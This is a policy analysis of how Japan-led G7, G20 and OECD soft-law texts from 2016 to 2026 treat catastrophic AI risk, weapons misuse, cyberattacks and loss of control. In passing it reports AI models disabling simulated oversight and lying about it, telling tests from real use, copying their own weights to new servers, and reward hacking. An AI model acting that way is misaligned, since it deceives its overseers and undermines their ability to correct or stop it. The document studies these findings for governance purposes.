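# Frontier and catastrophic AI risk in Japan-led international instruments, 2016 to 2026

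## The risks, the instruments and the meaning of soft law

Since 2016 Japan has proposed or chaired a series of international texts on artificial intelligence (AI), none of them legally binding. The best known is the Hiroshima code (in full, the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems), which the leaders of the Group of Seven (G7) issued in October 2023, during Japan's presidency. It is part of the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7's work on advanced AI, which began at the Hiroshima summit in May 2023. Other governments have since built on that work. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a Paris-based body of mostly rich countries, now runs a voluntary questionnaire in which organisations describe how they apply the code.

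The texts cover many subjects, including privacy, bias, watermarks and economic development. Only some of their sentences concern the gravest risks, which are that AI could help someone build a mass-casualty weapon or attack computer systems, or that people could lose control of it. Observers disagree about whether Japan's diplomacy did anything useful about those risks. Their disagreement is hard to follow without a few definitions and some knowledge of how the G7 produces a text.

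### Frontier AI and catastrophic risk

General-purpose AI is software that can carry out many kinds of task, such as writing computer code or summarising documents. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so a model that was at the frontier when the G7 leaders met in Hiroshima is no longer there in 2026. The G7 instead used the term "advanced AI systems". In its code, which appears in *Documents of Achievement* from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, the term includes the most advanced foundation models (large models that developers adapt to many uses) and generative AI systems. The drafters set no threshold for computing power or test scores to determine which models count.

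Catastrophic risk is the risk of very large and hard-to-reverse harm, such as mass casualties or the failure of critical infrastructure. It is distinguished more by scale and permanence than by the kind of act involved. A hacker who empties one company's bank account causes ordinary harm, but could cause catastrophic harm by using the same skills to attack a national power grid in winter.

Such harm can come from misuse, where a person deliberately uses an AI system to do damage. Cyberattacks are the clearest example. Jiji Press reported in October 2026, in *G7 Ministers Vow Closer Cooperation on AI Safety*, that AI misuse was one suspected factor in a sharp rise in break-ins to Japanese companies' computers.

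Risk can also come from behaviour that nobody intended. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment that governments initiated at the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park, describes an experiment in which researchers told AI models to achieve a goal "at all costs". Models disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and, when confronted, made false statements about what they had done. Because the oversight was a laboratory mock-up, the result shows that such behaviour can occur, but not how often it would occur in ordinary use. Most unintended behaviour is far more mundane, such as inventing a court precedent or writing buggy code.

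The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A developer worried about misuse can refuse certain requests, check who its customers are and secure the files that contain the model. Those measures do little if the system itself works against its developer's intentions. That problem requires tests the model cannot game and a reliable way to stop it. The two risks can overlap, since a person could deliberately instruct a system to escape supervision, a case that Bengio and colleagues also discuss.

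Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer reliably supervise, correct or stop an AI system. Bengio and colleagues use the phrase more narrowly, for cases where one or more systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. They argue that this would require a system to have both the ability to undermine control and a tendency to use that ability, and people to have deployed it with enough access to do harm. Experts disagree widely about how likely this is. Some consider outcomes as extreme as human extinction plausible, while others expect that AI systems will never develop the necessary abilities, or that monitoring would catch the problem in time.

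Bengio and colleagues judged that the systems then available could not bring about such a scenario, though the relevant abilities were improving. Their evidence stops at December 2025, which is old for this field. In October 2026 the G7's digital ministers held a special online meeting amid what Jiji Press called growing concerns over "potential misuse and unintended behavior".

### How the G7 makes soft law

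Soft law consists of written norms that governments expect states or companies to follow but that no court or regulator enforces. Japan usually relies on it to govern AI, both at home and abroad. *Norms in New Technological Domains*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes how Japanese ministries publish non-binding guidelines and count on businesses to adopt them. CSIS thinks this may work in Japan because most firms there accept such norms as part of the customary relationship between government and industry.

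The same paper says that guidelines often fail to reach smaller firms and that malicious actors will not comply with them. Soft law can therefore address misuse only indirectly, by influencing developers to make their systems harder to abuse. It is also far from obvious that Japanese companies' habit of compliance carries over to AI developers in California, who have no such relationship with the Japanese government.

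Japan has worked internationally mainly through the G7, whose members are France, the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, Japan, Italy and Canada, together with the European Union. The seven countries take the presidency in that order, and each term runs from January to December, according to *The G7* by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Japan held the presidency in 2016 and 2023, and its next turn comes in 2030 if the order holds. The group has no permanent secretariat or formal rules of procedure. The presidency chooses the themes, and members usually decide by consensus, according to the G7/G20 Documents Database page *About G7*.

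In practice, a text starts when the presidency puts a subject on the year's agenda. Officials from the member governments then work on the wording in preparatory meetings, and ministers or leaders adopt the result. Ministers can pass work up to the leaders, or leaders can assign it to ministers. In April 2016 the ministers responsible for information and communications met in Takamatsu, Japan, and adopted three documents. Their chair, Sanae Takaichi, then told reporters that she wanted the leaders to take up the outcome at their summit a month later, according to the transcript from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, *G7 ICT Ministers' Meeting in Takamatsu, Kagawa Joint Press Conference* (2016). In 2023 the leaders acted first. They launched the Hiroshima AI Process in May, directed their ministers to develop a framework, and issued the code in October. The ministers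 agreed the wider policy framework in December.

The G7 adopts texts by consensus, which makes their wording weak evidence of any one government's intentions. One reluctant government can soften a sentence or keep it out, and the published version does not show what the chair first proposed. Readers therefore cannot tell from the wording alone whether a weak passage reflects Japan's own preference or the most that the United States, the EU or the United Kingdom would accept.

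The G7 has no staff of its own, so it relies on the OECD's. At Takamatsu, Takaichi called on the G7 to work with the OECD and other international organisations on principles for AI development. The Hiroshima code builds on the AI Principles that the OECD adopted in 2019. In March 2024 the G7 ministers asked the OECD to find ways to monitor how organisations apply the code. The OECD tested a questionnaire with 20 organisations in 10 countries that summer and opened the permanent version, the reporting framework, in February 2025. *Hiroshima AI Process*, a timeline by the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), lists these steps. CAIDP is an advocacy group that takes part in the process and wants it to lead to binding rules. The OECD serves as drafter and secretariat, with no power to inspect or punish companies.

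The G7 did not conclude a treaty, so there is nothing for parliaments to ratify and no court in which to bring a complaint. Its code offers "voluntary guidance" that each jurisdiction can apply in its own way. Germany's Federal Ministry of Health says in *The Group of Seven* that G7 decisions are not legally binding but have "considerable political impact", since other countries and international organisations look to them. Because Germany is a G7 member, this claim needs to be tested against what companies and states went on to do.

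A statute can compel very little. Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025, for example, carries no penalties.

### The instruments, 2016 to 2026

Japan's part in these texts varies. It proposed the Takamatsu principles, the eight principles for AI research and development that Takaichi put before the ministers in 2016, and it chaired the negotiation of the Hiroshima code. From 2024 onwards, other presidencies issued texts on the same foundation, and Japan was one of seven members in those talks. The Japanese ministry's website sorts the Hiroshima documents by presidency, with Japan for 2023, Italy for 2024 and Canada for 2025. Credit can also shift, as when the ministers meeting in Montréal in December 2025 described the reporting framework as developed under Italy's presidency.

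Japan separately launched the Friends Group in May 2024, while Italy held the G7 presidency, to gather countries inside and outside the G7 that support the Hiroshima AI Process. CAIDP counted 66 member countries and regions in March 2026. Joining the group is also voluntary.

| Date | Instrument | Who led it |
|---|---|---|
| April 2016 | Takamatsu principles | Japan, as G7 presidency |
| May 2019 | OECD AI Principles | OECD, with Japan taking part |
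| June 2019 | G20 AI Principles | Japan, as G20 presidency |
| 30 October 2023 | Hiroshima guiding principles and Hiroshima code | Japan, as G7 presidency |
| December 2023 | Hiroshima AI Process Comprehensive Policy Framework | Japan, as G7 presidency |
| 15 March 2024 | Trento ministerial declaration | Italy, as G7 presidency |
| May 2024 | Friends Group | Japan |
| 15 October 2024 | Cernobbio ministerial statement | Italy, as G7 presidency |
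| 7 February 2025 | Reporting framework | OECD, for the G7 |
| 17 June 2025 | Kananaskis leaders' statement on AI | Canada, as G7 presidency |
| 9 December 2025 | Montréal ministerial declaration | Canada, as G7 presidency |
| 16 March 2026 | Friends Group Action Plan 2026 | Japan |
| 20 October 2026 | G7 chair's statement on frontier AI security | France, as G7 presidency |

The entries do not all have the same standing. The Takamatsu principles were a Japanese proposal, not one of the three documents that the ministers adopted. Tsuchiya (2018), in slides for a United Nations forum on the information society, called the paper with the eight principles "tentative". The other ministers did accept Takaichi's suggestion that the G7 lead an international discussion toward a "non-regulatory and non-binding international framework". The Japan Times (2016) likewise reported general support for further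 discussion. The newest entry is a chair's statement. The Japanese editor 春夏冬 (2026) reported on it two days after the meeting, in *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢*. The presidency ordinarily issues such a statement in its own name, so the members do not have to agree on every line.

Takaichi, who presented the 2016 principles as communications minister, is Japan's prime minister in 2026. On 9 November 2026, she joined the French government's meeting on AI security and named cyberattacks and loss of control as new security challenges, according to Jiji Press' *Takaichi Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted Meeting*. Some states, companies and civil society figures signed a joint declaration, the Paris Call, the same day. Her government did not sign it, according to ASCII's *高市首相、フロンティアAIの「制御の喪失」リスクに言及 悪用だけでなく、人が止められなくなる危険性も* (2026). Although the Paris Call is not a Japanese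 instrument, Japan's absence from it is relevant to what Tokyo is willing to sign.

### Six questions for every text

The texts are awkward to compare because some were written ten years apart and for different readers, such as ministers and company engineers, but the same six questions can be asked of each.

1. Does the text name the misuse of AI for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons?
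2. Does it name offensive cyber capability?
3. Does it name loss of control or self-replication?
4. Does it set a point at which development or release must stop?
5. Does it require outside checking?
6. Does it attach a consequence to non-compliance?

CBRN misuse heads the list because developers have found it hard to exclude. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers released models with extra safeguards after they could not rule out, through testing, that the models would help novices build biological or chemical weapons. Offensive cyber capability is the ability to find and exploit weaknesses in software. In one competition an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, and defenders want that skill as much as attackers do.

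Self-replication, in which a system copies itself onto other machines, is related to loss of control because a system with copies elsewhere is hard to switch off. Bengio and colleagues found that models could not yet reliably complete key steps of self-replication, although in at least one laboratory study a model copied to new servers what the researchers had presented to it as its own code and weights (the numerical values a model learns in training).

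The fourth question is whether there is a capability threshold at which work halts or the model stays unreleased until something changes. The fifth is whether anyone other than the developer has to examine the model. Bengio and colleagues note that developers have reasons to keep important information to themselves, and that competition can push them to put speed ahead of risk management. An outside examiner partly addresses both problems, but not a third they raise, which is that some models can now tell a test from real use. The sixth question covers fines and bans, as well as milder consequences such as removing a company's name from a public list.

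Questions one to three measure what the drafters noticed, and the other three measure what they were prepared to ask of anyone. A text can do well on one half and badly on the other. For example, if a code only tells developers to pay attention to biological weapons, a company could test its model, find that it gives real help to someone planning an attack, publish the finding and release the model anyway without violating the code. Conversely, a rule that no AI system may go on sale until an independent laboratory has passed it could stop a dangerous model even if the rule never mentioned weapons.

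Naming a risk still has some value, because it helps evaluators decide what to test for and gives journalists and legislators a basis for holding a company to account later. But a government gives up very little by agreeing to name a risk, while a stopping point can prevent a developer from launching a product, and a government that hosts such developers will be under pressure over this when it negotiates.

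The voluntary form of the G7 texts explains only part of what they leave out. A body without courts or inspectors can hardly impose penalties, so the answer to the sixth question will almost always be "no". The answer to the fourth or fifth could still be "yes", because a voluntary code can describe the result at which a signatory should stop, or ask it to let outsiders in, and leave it free to refuse. Where a G7 text omits those two points, the reason must be what the governments wanted or could agree on.

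## Control and safety in Japan's proposals of 2016 to 2019

The Japanese communications ministry published both the chair's opening proposal and the result of the G7 meeting in Takamatsu on 29 and 30 April 2016, so readers can compare the two, which they can't do for most G7 meetings.

*Proposal of Discussion toward Formulation of AI R&D Guideline*, a one-page handout from the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, lists eight principles for developers: transparency, user assistance, controllability, security, safety, privacy, ethics and accountability. Each has a one-line explanation. Controllability is explained as "Ensuring controllability of the AI network system by humans". Under the safety principle, developers should take care that the system does not endanger "the lives/bodies of users and third parties". The ministry used "AI network system" to mean a communications network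 with AI among its components. The proposal focused more on many linked machines, such as robots, cars and drones, than on one very capable model.

Japan's proposal reflected both concern about AI and hope for its economic benefits. AlphaGo, a Google program, had just beaten a Go grandmaster. Shortly before the meeting, The Japan Times reported concern that AI could eventually threaten humans. The same article included a government estimate that AI would bring Japan about ¥121 trillion by 2045.

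In her handout, Takaichi only called it "necessary to begin discussions" toward an international guideline, and the framework she put to the ministers was non-regulatory and non-binding. Some of the press had expected more. The Nation Thailand's *Artificial intelligence rules on agenda for G-7 tech ministers* described Tokyo as seeking international rules "with which AI developers will have to comply".

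### What the ministers adopted

The ministers adopted a charter, a joint declaration and an annex listing opportunities for collaboration. In the declaration, the G7 ICT Ministers (2016) mention AI in one of 34 paragraphs, where they list it with the Internet of Things, big data, 5G and robotics as a technology whose development they want to encourage. They add that their policies should take account of "the broader societal and economic implications" of such technologies. They apply none of the eight principles to AI and say nothing about human control. In another paragraph, they oppose general rules that would make access to the source code of mass-market software a condition of selling it, though they recognise governments' interest in assessing the security of such products.

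The charter has even less. It mentions only strategies to gain from innovation and new technology, according to a footnote in ＡＩネットワーク化検討会議's *ＡＩネットワーク化の影響とリスク* (2016), a report on the impacts and risks of AI networking by an expert panel of the ministry. The proposal survived in the annex, as an item on discussing future principles for networked AI and sharing information about its effects. The annex collected initiatives from individual members, so an entry there committed the others to very little.

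The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Outcomes of the G7 ICT Ministers' Meeting in Takamatsu, Kagawa* (2016) introduces most results with "we agreed", but the item on AI with "Japan proposed". The other countries had agreed only to continue discussions.

There is little sign that anyone opposed the principles, but the other governments seem to have had different priorities. According to the transcript from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, Takaichi said at the closing press conference that people expected AI to match human intelligence some day. The British, EU, Italian, American and German delegates who spoke after her talked about internet access, data flows and digital industry, and none of them mentioned AI.

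Japan then softened its own proposal. The *Follow up Report of the Charter and the Joint Declaration*, which Japan wrote as the 2016 presidency, suggested that the G7 deepen its discussion of development principles, and that "it may be necessary to focus on the benefits" of AI networking in doing so. When the ministers met in Turin in September 2017, they credited the Takamatsu meeting with starting the debate. The extracts that Tsuchiya reproduces mention Japan's work on guidelines in brackets, as an example of events that had fostered an exchange of views. The main declaration refers to "human-centric" AI that drives innovation and growth.

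### Loss of control in the 2016 risk scenarios

The expert panel's report of June 2016 explains what the drafters feared, at least for robots, while the one-line principles do not. The panel, ＡＩネットワーク化検討会議, wrote short scenarios and gave each a likely time of arrival, a probability, a scale of damage and a suggested response. It divided the timing into four stages, in which AI systems first work separately, then form networks with each other, then extend human abilities, and finally coexist with people throughout society.

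Loss of control is a separate category in these tables. In one scenario, an attacker hijacks a robot's firmware (the built-in software that runs the device) or feeds it a false update, and the robot goes out of control. The panel placed this scenario in the first stage, rated its probability low and its damage large, and noted that the failure could spread to other robots. It suggested cutting the robot off from the network, stopping or restarting it, and then restoring it. In another scenario, set in the 2020s, a partly self-driving car malfunctions and its driver is too out of practice to take over. The panel rated both probability and damage medium, and its remedies include tests and training to maintain drivers' skills.

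In one scenario from the fourth stage, robots abandoned by their owners, which the panel called "stray robots", band together and demand the vote and other rights. The panel rated this as unlikely but very damaging, and classed it as a risk to democracy with loss of control as a secondary effect. The responses it listed included a registration scheme for robots and advance restrictions on developing AI that might rebel against humans. These restrictions are the closest that any Japanese text of the period comes to setting a point at which development should stop. The panel did not say how to recognise such AI beforehand, and the later guidelines did not include the idea.

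Writing the scenarios changed the panel's view of when loss of control could occur. In its interim report of April 2016, the panel had expected it only in the fourth stage, when highly autonomous systems might run amok. By June it had concluded that small, local losses of control could come much earlier and needed a prompt response. This finding was sensible, but it also shifted attention from autonomous systems in the distant future to hacked robots and drivers who were out of practice.

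The panel acknowledged pessimists' fears that AI would outdo humans, take their jobs and rule them, but answered that humans still designed the systems and wrote the rules. In a footnote, it cited Ray Kurzweil's forecast that AI would begin to reproduce and improve itself by 2045. Most members of an earlier study group had rejected that date for AI equal to humans, but the group thought that AI surpassing humans was achievable in the longer run.

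The misuse scenarios are mostly about crime. In one, a friendly-looking humanoid robot collects the money in a telephone scam. In another, a foreigner uses a remotely operated robot to "enter" Japan without an immigration check, which the panel feared could help terrorists. In others, hackers break into robots or the cloud services behind them, and the panel gave both a high probability. AI is the target in all the hacking cases. No scenario involves using AI to find a weakness, write an attack, or design a pathogen or chemical weapon, risks that appear only in the Hiroshima code of 2023.

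### The draft guidelines of 2017

In October 2016 the ministry set up a successor panel, the Conference toward AI Network Society, to turn the principles into guidelines that it could take to the G7 and the OECD. Its members included professors, executives from NEC, Fujitsu, Hitachi and NTT Data, and representatives of Google, Microsoft and IBM. The panel's *Draft AI R&D Guidelines for International Discussions*, dated 28 July 2017, has nine principles, with a commentary on each. Eight are the Takamatsu principles, and the added one covers collaboration between systems.

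The drafters named the risk outright. In the statement of purpose they gave "lack of transparency and loss of control" as examples of what the guidelines should mitigate. The commentary on controllability then sets out what a developer might do, in roughly this order:

1. Before release, check that the system is formally consistent and that it does in substance what it should.
2. Run experiments in a closed space, such as a laboratory or a sandbox (an isolated test environment), before putting the system to practical use.
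3. Consider whether supervision, such as monitoring and warnings, would be effective.
4. Consider whether countermeasures, such as shutting the system down, cutting it off from networks or repairing it, would be effective.

Humans or "other trustworthy AI systems" can do the supervising. The conference's draft annual report, *報告書2017（案）* (2017), issued under the conference's Japanese name, ＡＩネットワーク社会推進会議, listed technology for monitoring, stopping and disconnecting other AI systems as a task for future research.

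A footnote lists two problems the tests should check for. The first is reward hacking, in which a system formally achieves the goal it was given but not what the developer meant. For example, a cleaning robot that is rewarded whenever it sees no dirt might cover its own camera. The drafters took the concept from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues that was then about a year old. The second is a system that starts to behave in unintended ways because it goes on learning after release. Both problems can arise from the developer's own system without a hacker or a careless driver, which is much closer to what researchers in 2026 mean by loss of control.

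The operative wording, however, had weakened since Takamatsu. The principle of "ensuring controllability" by humans had become one that developers "should pay attention to the controllability of AI systems", without the words "by humans". Supervision and countermeasures needed to be effective only "to the extent possible" given the technology, so a developer whose technology allowed very little control could follow the guideline while providing very little.

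The safety principle also became narrower. Under it, developers should ensure that systems do not harm people or property "through actuators or other devices" (actuators are the moving parts of a machine). The commentary recommends reducing the kinetic energy of moving parts and adding controls such as automatic braking. The principle would fit poorly with a system that harmed people by telling someone how to make a nerve agent, because the user would carry out the physical steps.

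The guidelines are also limited in scope. They apply when developers connect a system to a network and exclude work inside secure closed spaces, partly out of respect for academic freedom. This exempts work in closed laboratories, where the conference recommended testing for dangerous behaviour. The guidelines also do not name any test result that should keep a system off the network.

Artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broad abilities like a human's, appears in another footnote. The drafters assumed the guidelines would apply mainly to narrow AI already in use, but chose a definition that could later cover general systems. They defined AI software as software that changes its own outputs or programs as people use it, by learning or by other methods.

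### The objection that principles would chill research

Some engineers suspected that guidance of any kind would slow them down, and the drafters knew it. Slides from Chuo University (2017), the university of the drafting committee's chair, Susumu Hirano, include the question of whether guiding principles or "soft law" prevent the development of AI, and the gibe that engineers make the pie grow while lawyers only decide how to carve it up.

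The objection deserves more weight in Japan than it might elsewhere. CSIS observed that Japanese firms follow ministry guidelines by custom, so a laboratory there cannot freely ignore a voluntary guideline, and calling the text non-binding does not fully answer the objection.

The ministry's side responded mainly by writing limits into the draft. After a public consultation on the issues, the conference wrote in its preface that it was "NOT appropriate" to treat the guidelines as a step toward regulation. It also promised not to place excessive burdens on developers or hinder particular techniques, and stated that the transparency principle did not require anyone to disclose algorithms, source code or training data. The laboratory exemption was another of these concessions.

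Koichi Hori, the committee's technical adviser, made a more positive case. In *What Can Artificial Intelligence (AI) Be?* (2016), he wrote that one could not simply tell an anxious public not to worry, or respond by giving up AI research. In accompanying material, he argued that manufacturers would themselves benefit from following a well-made guideline. He also wanted the guidelines to vary with the purpose, technology and context of use, but the published draft applied a single set of principles to every field.

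Preferred Networks, a Japanese machine-learning company, made a different criticism of the draft in comments to another government council in May 2018. It pointed out that ordinary software already changes its output in response to data. For example, a program that converts typed Japanese syllables into characters reorders its suggestions according to the user's earlier choices, so it would count as AI under the draft. The company argued that the ministry should say so if it meant information systems in general. If the ministry meant general AI, the company said, no technical path to it was in sight, and debates modelled on fiction could distract people from realistic risks.

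The first of these criticisms has held up better than the second. A definition that covers a typing aid is too broad to focus attention on dangerous systems, and in 2023 the G7 covered only advanced systems. It needed to do so because general-purpose models had arrived, whether or not they deserve the older name.

According to one account, Preferred Networks left the ministry's conference in protest at the draft. The public documents do not settle whether this happened. Nobody from the company is on the member lists of June and July 2017, which is equally consistent with its having left and with its never having joined. The company does not mention leaving in its 2018 comments.

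### What remained in the G20 principles of 2019

In Japan, the ministry shifted its focus from AI developers to users. According to the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, the conference published draft principles for using AI in July 2018 and guidelines for its use in August 2019. International work on principles moved to the OECD. In June 2019, the G20 ministers for trade and the digital economy adopted the G20 AI Principles at Tsukuba, taking the text from the OECD's May 2019 Recommendation on AI.

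In *Recommendations for the G7 Hiroshima Summit*, Ken Sakamura, a computer scientist at Toyo University, traces both sets of principles back to the Takamatsu proposal. His chronology is correct, and the discussion Japan had asked for ended in a text that China, Russia and India also accepted. However, few of the details in Japan's own draft were adopted.

The G20 text no longer includes controllability as a principle. Its five principles cover inclusive growth; human-centred values and fairness; transparency; robustness, security and safety; and accountability. Human control appears as an example under the second, which calls on those who develop or operate AI to put in place safeguards "such as capacity for human determination". The text does not mention shutting down or disconnecting a system. Its recommendations to governments include controlled test environments as a way to help AI move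 from research into use. In 2017, the purpose of such environments had been to discover whether a system would stay under control.

The later text has a broader safety clause, under which AI systems should pose no "unreasonable safety risk" in normal use, foreseeable misuse or other adverse conditions. Japan's draft had tied safety to moving parts and had no such general clause on misuse. "Foreseeable misuse" could cover the use of AI for biological weapons, although the ministers gave no such example.

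When the OECD revised its Recommendation in May 2024, it added a provision for mechanisms to override, repair or safely decommission AI systems that risk causing undue harm or behave in undesired ways. This is close to what Japan had proposed in 2017.

### Early on loss of control, or ordinary product safety?

The answers to the six questions follow. They cover the 2016 report because it shows what the drafters had in mind, although no government adopted it.

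| Text | CBRN weapons | Offensive cyber capability | Loss of control or self-replication | Stopping point | Outside checking | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takamatsu principles, 2016 | No | No | Controllability only | No | No | No |
| G7 joint declaration, 2016 | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Risk scenarios, 2016 | No | No, only attacks on AI | Loss of control | Suggested once | No | No |
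| Draft R&D guidelines, 2017 | No | No | Loss of control | No | No | No |
| G20 AI Principles, 2019 | No | No | No | No | No | No |

The claim that Japan was early on loss of control therefore rests on the third question, and mostly on texts that no other government signed. The claim has some support, since an official Japanese panel treated loss of control as a category of risk in 2016, and its successor connected the term to reward hacking, closed testing and shutdown in 2017. Few other governments were writing in such terms, although the 2016 panel noted that the White House had scheduled a workshop on AI safety and control in Pittsburgh for June of that year.

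On the rival reading, these were product-safety clauses like those engineers write for lifts and industrial robots. Much of the vocabulary supports this reading, such as firmware, driver training, kinetic energy and automatic braking. So does the laboratory exemption, because product safety concerns what reaches the customer. The main remedy in the scenarios is to unplug the machine and restart it, which works on a faulty robot but would be less reliable against a system that had learned to avoid being switched off. The proposals told developers to consider whether shutdown would be effective, but did not discuss the possibility that the system itself might make it ineffective.

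Product safety explains the 2016 principles and most of the scenarios better than loss of control does. It does not explain the footnote on reward hacking or the call for research into AI that supervises other AI, and on those two points the 2017 draft guidelines were ahead of the diplomacy of the time. Takaichi's reference to loss of control as prime minister in 2026 is poor evidence that she meant the same thing in 2016. The term used at Takamatsu was "controllability", which was third in the list of eight principles, and the systems that give it its present meaning did not yet exist.

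## What the Hiroshima code says about severe risks

In April 2023, about five months after ChatGPT's release, the G7's digital ministers met in Takasaki, Japan, and planned further talks on generative AI. *AI に関する国際的なルールメイキングと生成 AI のインパクト* (上河辺, 2023), an article for the Japanese foundation JIPDEC, lists the themes they chose as AI governance, intellectual property, transparency, disinformation and responsible use. The leaders' communiqué from Hiroshima on 20 May covered much the same topics. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported that the leaders wanted a working group to "tackle issues from copyright to disinformation". Weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control were not among the topics.

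The leaders told their ministers to create the Hiroshima AI Process by the end of the year, with the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI, an international forum whose secretariat is at the OECD. The working group first met on 31 May. In June Japan sent the G7 members a questionnaire about generative AI and asked the OECD to analyse the answers.

### Which risks the G7 governments ranked highest

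The OECD published the survey results on 7 September 2023 in *G7 Hiroshima Process on Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. According to 上河辺, all respondents named disinformation and the resulting manipulation of opinion as a risk of generative AI. Most also named intellectual property infringement and threats to privacy.

Canada's privacy commissioner told parliamentarians that the G7 ministers were most concerned about disinformation, followed by copyright, privacy, and exaggerated bias and discrimination (openparliament.ca). On 25 October 2023, the commissioner again said disinformation worried the ministers most (openparliament.ca, 2023). Five days later, the G7 leaders issued the Hiroshima code, which has biological weapons near the top of its list of risks.

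The survey is weak evidence of what governments feared. Only G7 members answered it, and the OECD called the results a "snapshot in time" of trends in the first half of 2023. The stocktaking also started from priorities in the Hiroshima communiqué, so the answers may partly reflect topics the leaders had already chosen. Every government could also mention a risk that none of them considered the most destructive. Still, the survey was the G7's main shared evidence on risk when its officials began to write the code.

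The G7 digital ministers (2023) met online on the day the OECD published its report, and took their priorities from it. They listed transparency, disinformation, intellectual property, privacy, fairness, and "security and safety, amongst others". Concerns about mass-casualty weapons would have to fall under that last phrase. The misuse of AI they singled out was political, such as using it to suppress free expression.

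The ministers also called a code for developers one of the "most urgent priorities for global society", and drafted ten principles for it. The first would have developers take appropriate safety measures and consider societal risks before releasing a system. Others covered watermarks, security against insider threats and safety research. None of the ten mentioned CBRN weapons, offensive cyber capability or self-replication.

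### The additions of October 2023

All three first appear in the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, which the leaders issued on 30 October, less than eight weeks after the ministers' statement. The code turned the ten draft principles into actions and added one on training data and intellectual property, making eleven. It also expanded the first principle into a duty to identify, evaluate and mitigate risks throughout a system's life, with a list of seven kinds of risk to consider. Much of the list came from commitments that American AI companies had made to the White House in July.

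In their announcement, the *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders* (2023), the G7 leaders welcomed the code, called on developers to commit to it and promised to review and update it as necessary. They wrote of a need to "manage risks" but gave no examples, and they did not repeat the code's list or mention weapons.

On 1 December the digital ministers of the G7 (2023) completed the Comprehensive Policy Framework, which consists of the OECD report, the guiding principles, the code and a set of joint projects. The eleven guiding principles have the same headings as the code's actions and had applied to developers. The ministers extended them to everyone who deploys or uses advanced AI, explicitly including users of open-source systems, and added a twelfth principle on responsible use and digital literacy.

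The December additions contain little on severe risk. In the twelfth principle, the ministers gave disinformation as an example of a risk that AI could make worse. They also welcomed the Global Challenge, an international project to promote trust and counter disinformation. The concerns of the spring survey therefore continued to shape the G7's joint work, while discussion of the gravest risks remained in the code, mostly in one list.

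### The statement on unacceptable systems

In the preamble, the G7 governments ask organisations to follow the code "in line with a risk-based approach" (greater precautions for greater dangers) while governments work on more lasting rules. The code applies to design and development as well as use, so it goes further than Japan's 2017 draft guidelines, which exempted work in closed laboratories.

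The strongest sentence on severe risk is also in the preamble. Organisations should not develop or deploy advanced systems in ways that undermine democratic values, do particular harm to individuals or communities, facilitate terrorism, promote criminal misuse or "pose substantial risks to safety ...", all of which the code calls "not acceptable".

Read on its own, the sentence is close to a prohibition. It covers a model that helps terrorists make a pathogen, and because it applies to development, it covers such a model even if the company never releases it. But the drafters did not define a "substantial" risk, describe a test for it, or name anyone to decide. They also referred to "ways" of developing and deploying systems, so a company could argue that a dangerous model becomes acceptable once only trusted customers can use it, which may well be true in some cases.

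Action 1 uses a different standard, under which testing and mitigation should ensure that systems do not pose "unreasonable risks". A substantial risk might be reasonable if the benefits were large enough, and the drafters did not explain which standard prevails. The OECD later asked developers how they themselves define or classify risks, giving "unreasonable risks" as an example, in the pilot version of its questionnaire, the *Reporting Framework for the International Code of Conduct* (2024).

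### Testing and the list of risks in Action 1

In Action 1, the code's main duty on testing, the G7 governments ask developers to combine internal tests with "independent external testing measures", using methods such as red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system do harm. The tests should take place in secure environments and at several points in a system's life, particularly before release. Developers should fix or reduce the problems they find, document what they do, and try to keep a traceable record of their data, processes and decisions.

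The list of risks follows.

| Risk in Action 1 | What the drafters mention under it |
|---|---|
| CBRN | Lower barriers to developing, designing, acquiring or using weapons, including for non-state actors |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | Finding vulnerabilities, exploiting them and using them in operations, with a reminder that these skills also help defenders |
| Health and safety | Effects of system interaction and tool use, including control of physical systems and interference with critical infrastructure |
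| Self-replication | Models that copy themselves or train other models |
| Harm to society, individuals and communities | Bias, discrimination and violations of law, including privacy law |
| Threats to democratic values and human rights | Disinformation and harm to privacy |
| Chain reactions | One event whose effects spread to as much as a whole city, field of activity or community |

The main concerns of the September survey now come fifth and sixth among the code's eleven actions, and copyright has moved to last. The code does not describe this order as a ranking, but most of the actions address dangers that the ministers had not mentioned in September.

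Organisations "commit to devote attention to the following risks as appropriate" when they plan and carry out their tests. "Commit" is firmer than the "should" and "are encouraged to" of most other provisions, but it applies only to devoting attention. A developer could meet the commitment by discussing biological weapons at a planning meeting, deciding that its model was too weak to help anyone build one, and running no test.

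The words "as appropriate" let developers skip tests that would waste effort. A company that makes an image generator, for example, has no need to test whether its model can design a nerve agent. But the same words also let the developer of a far more capable model skip a test that outsiders would consider essential. Under the code, developers should document their testing measures, but they are not asked to explain why they left a test out.

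A sentence after the list asks for more than attention to the risks. In it, organisations commit to work with others "to assess and adopt mitigation measures to address these risks", without the qualifier "as appropriate". A company that had endorsed the code, found that its model gave real help to a weapon-maker and released the model unchanged would fall short of this commitment. The code does not specify how much mitigation is enough.

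The entry on CBRN weapons covers the risk that an AI system could make such weapons easier to build or obtain for people who previously could not do so. Evaluators can test for this, for instance by comparing what novices achieve with a model and with an ordinary search engine. The code does not specify a test method or how much extra help would be too much.

The Hiroshima code says that offensive cyber capability could have useful defensive applications and "might be appropriate to include in a system". The point is sound, but a developer that finds a very strong offensive capability can cite the code in support of releasing it.

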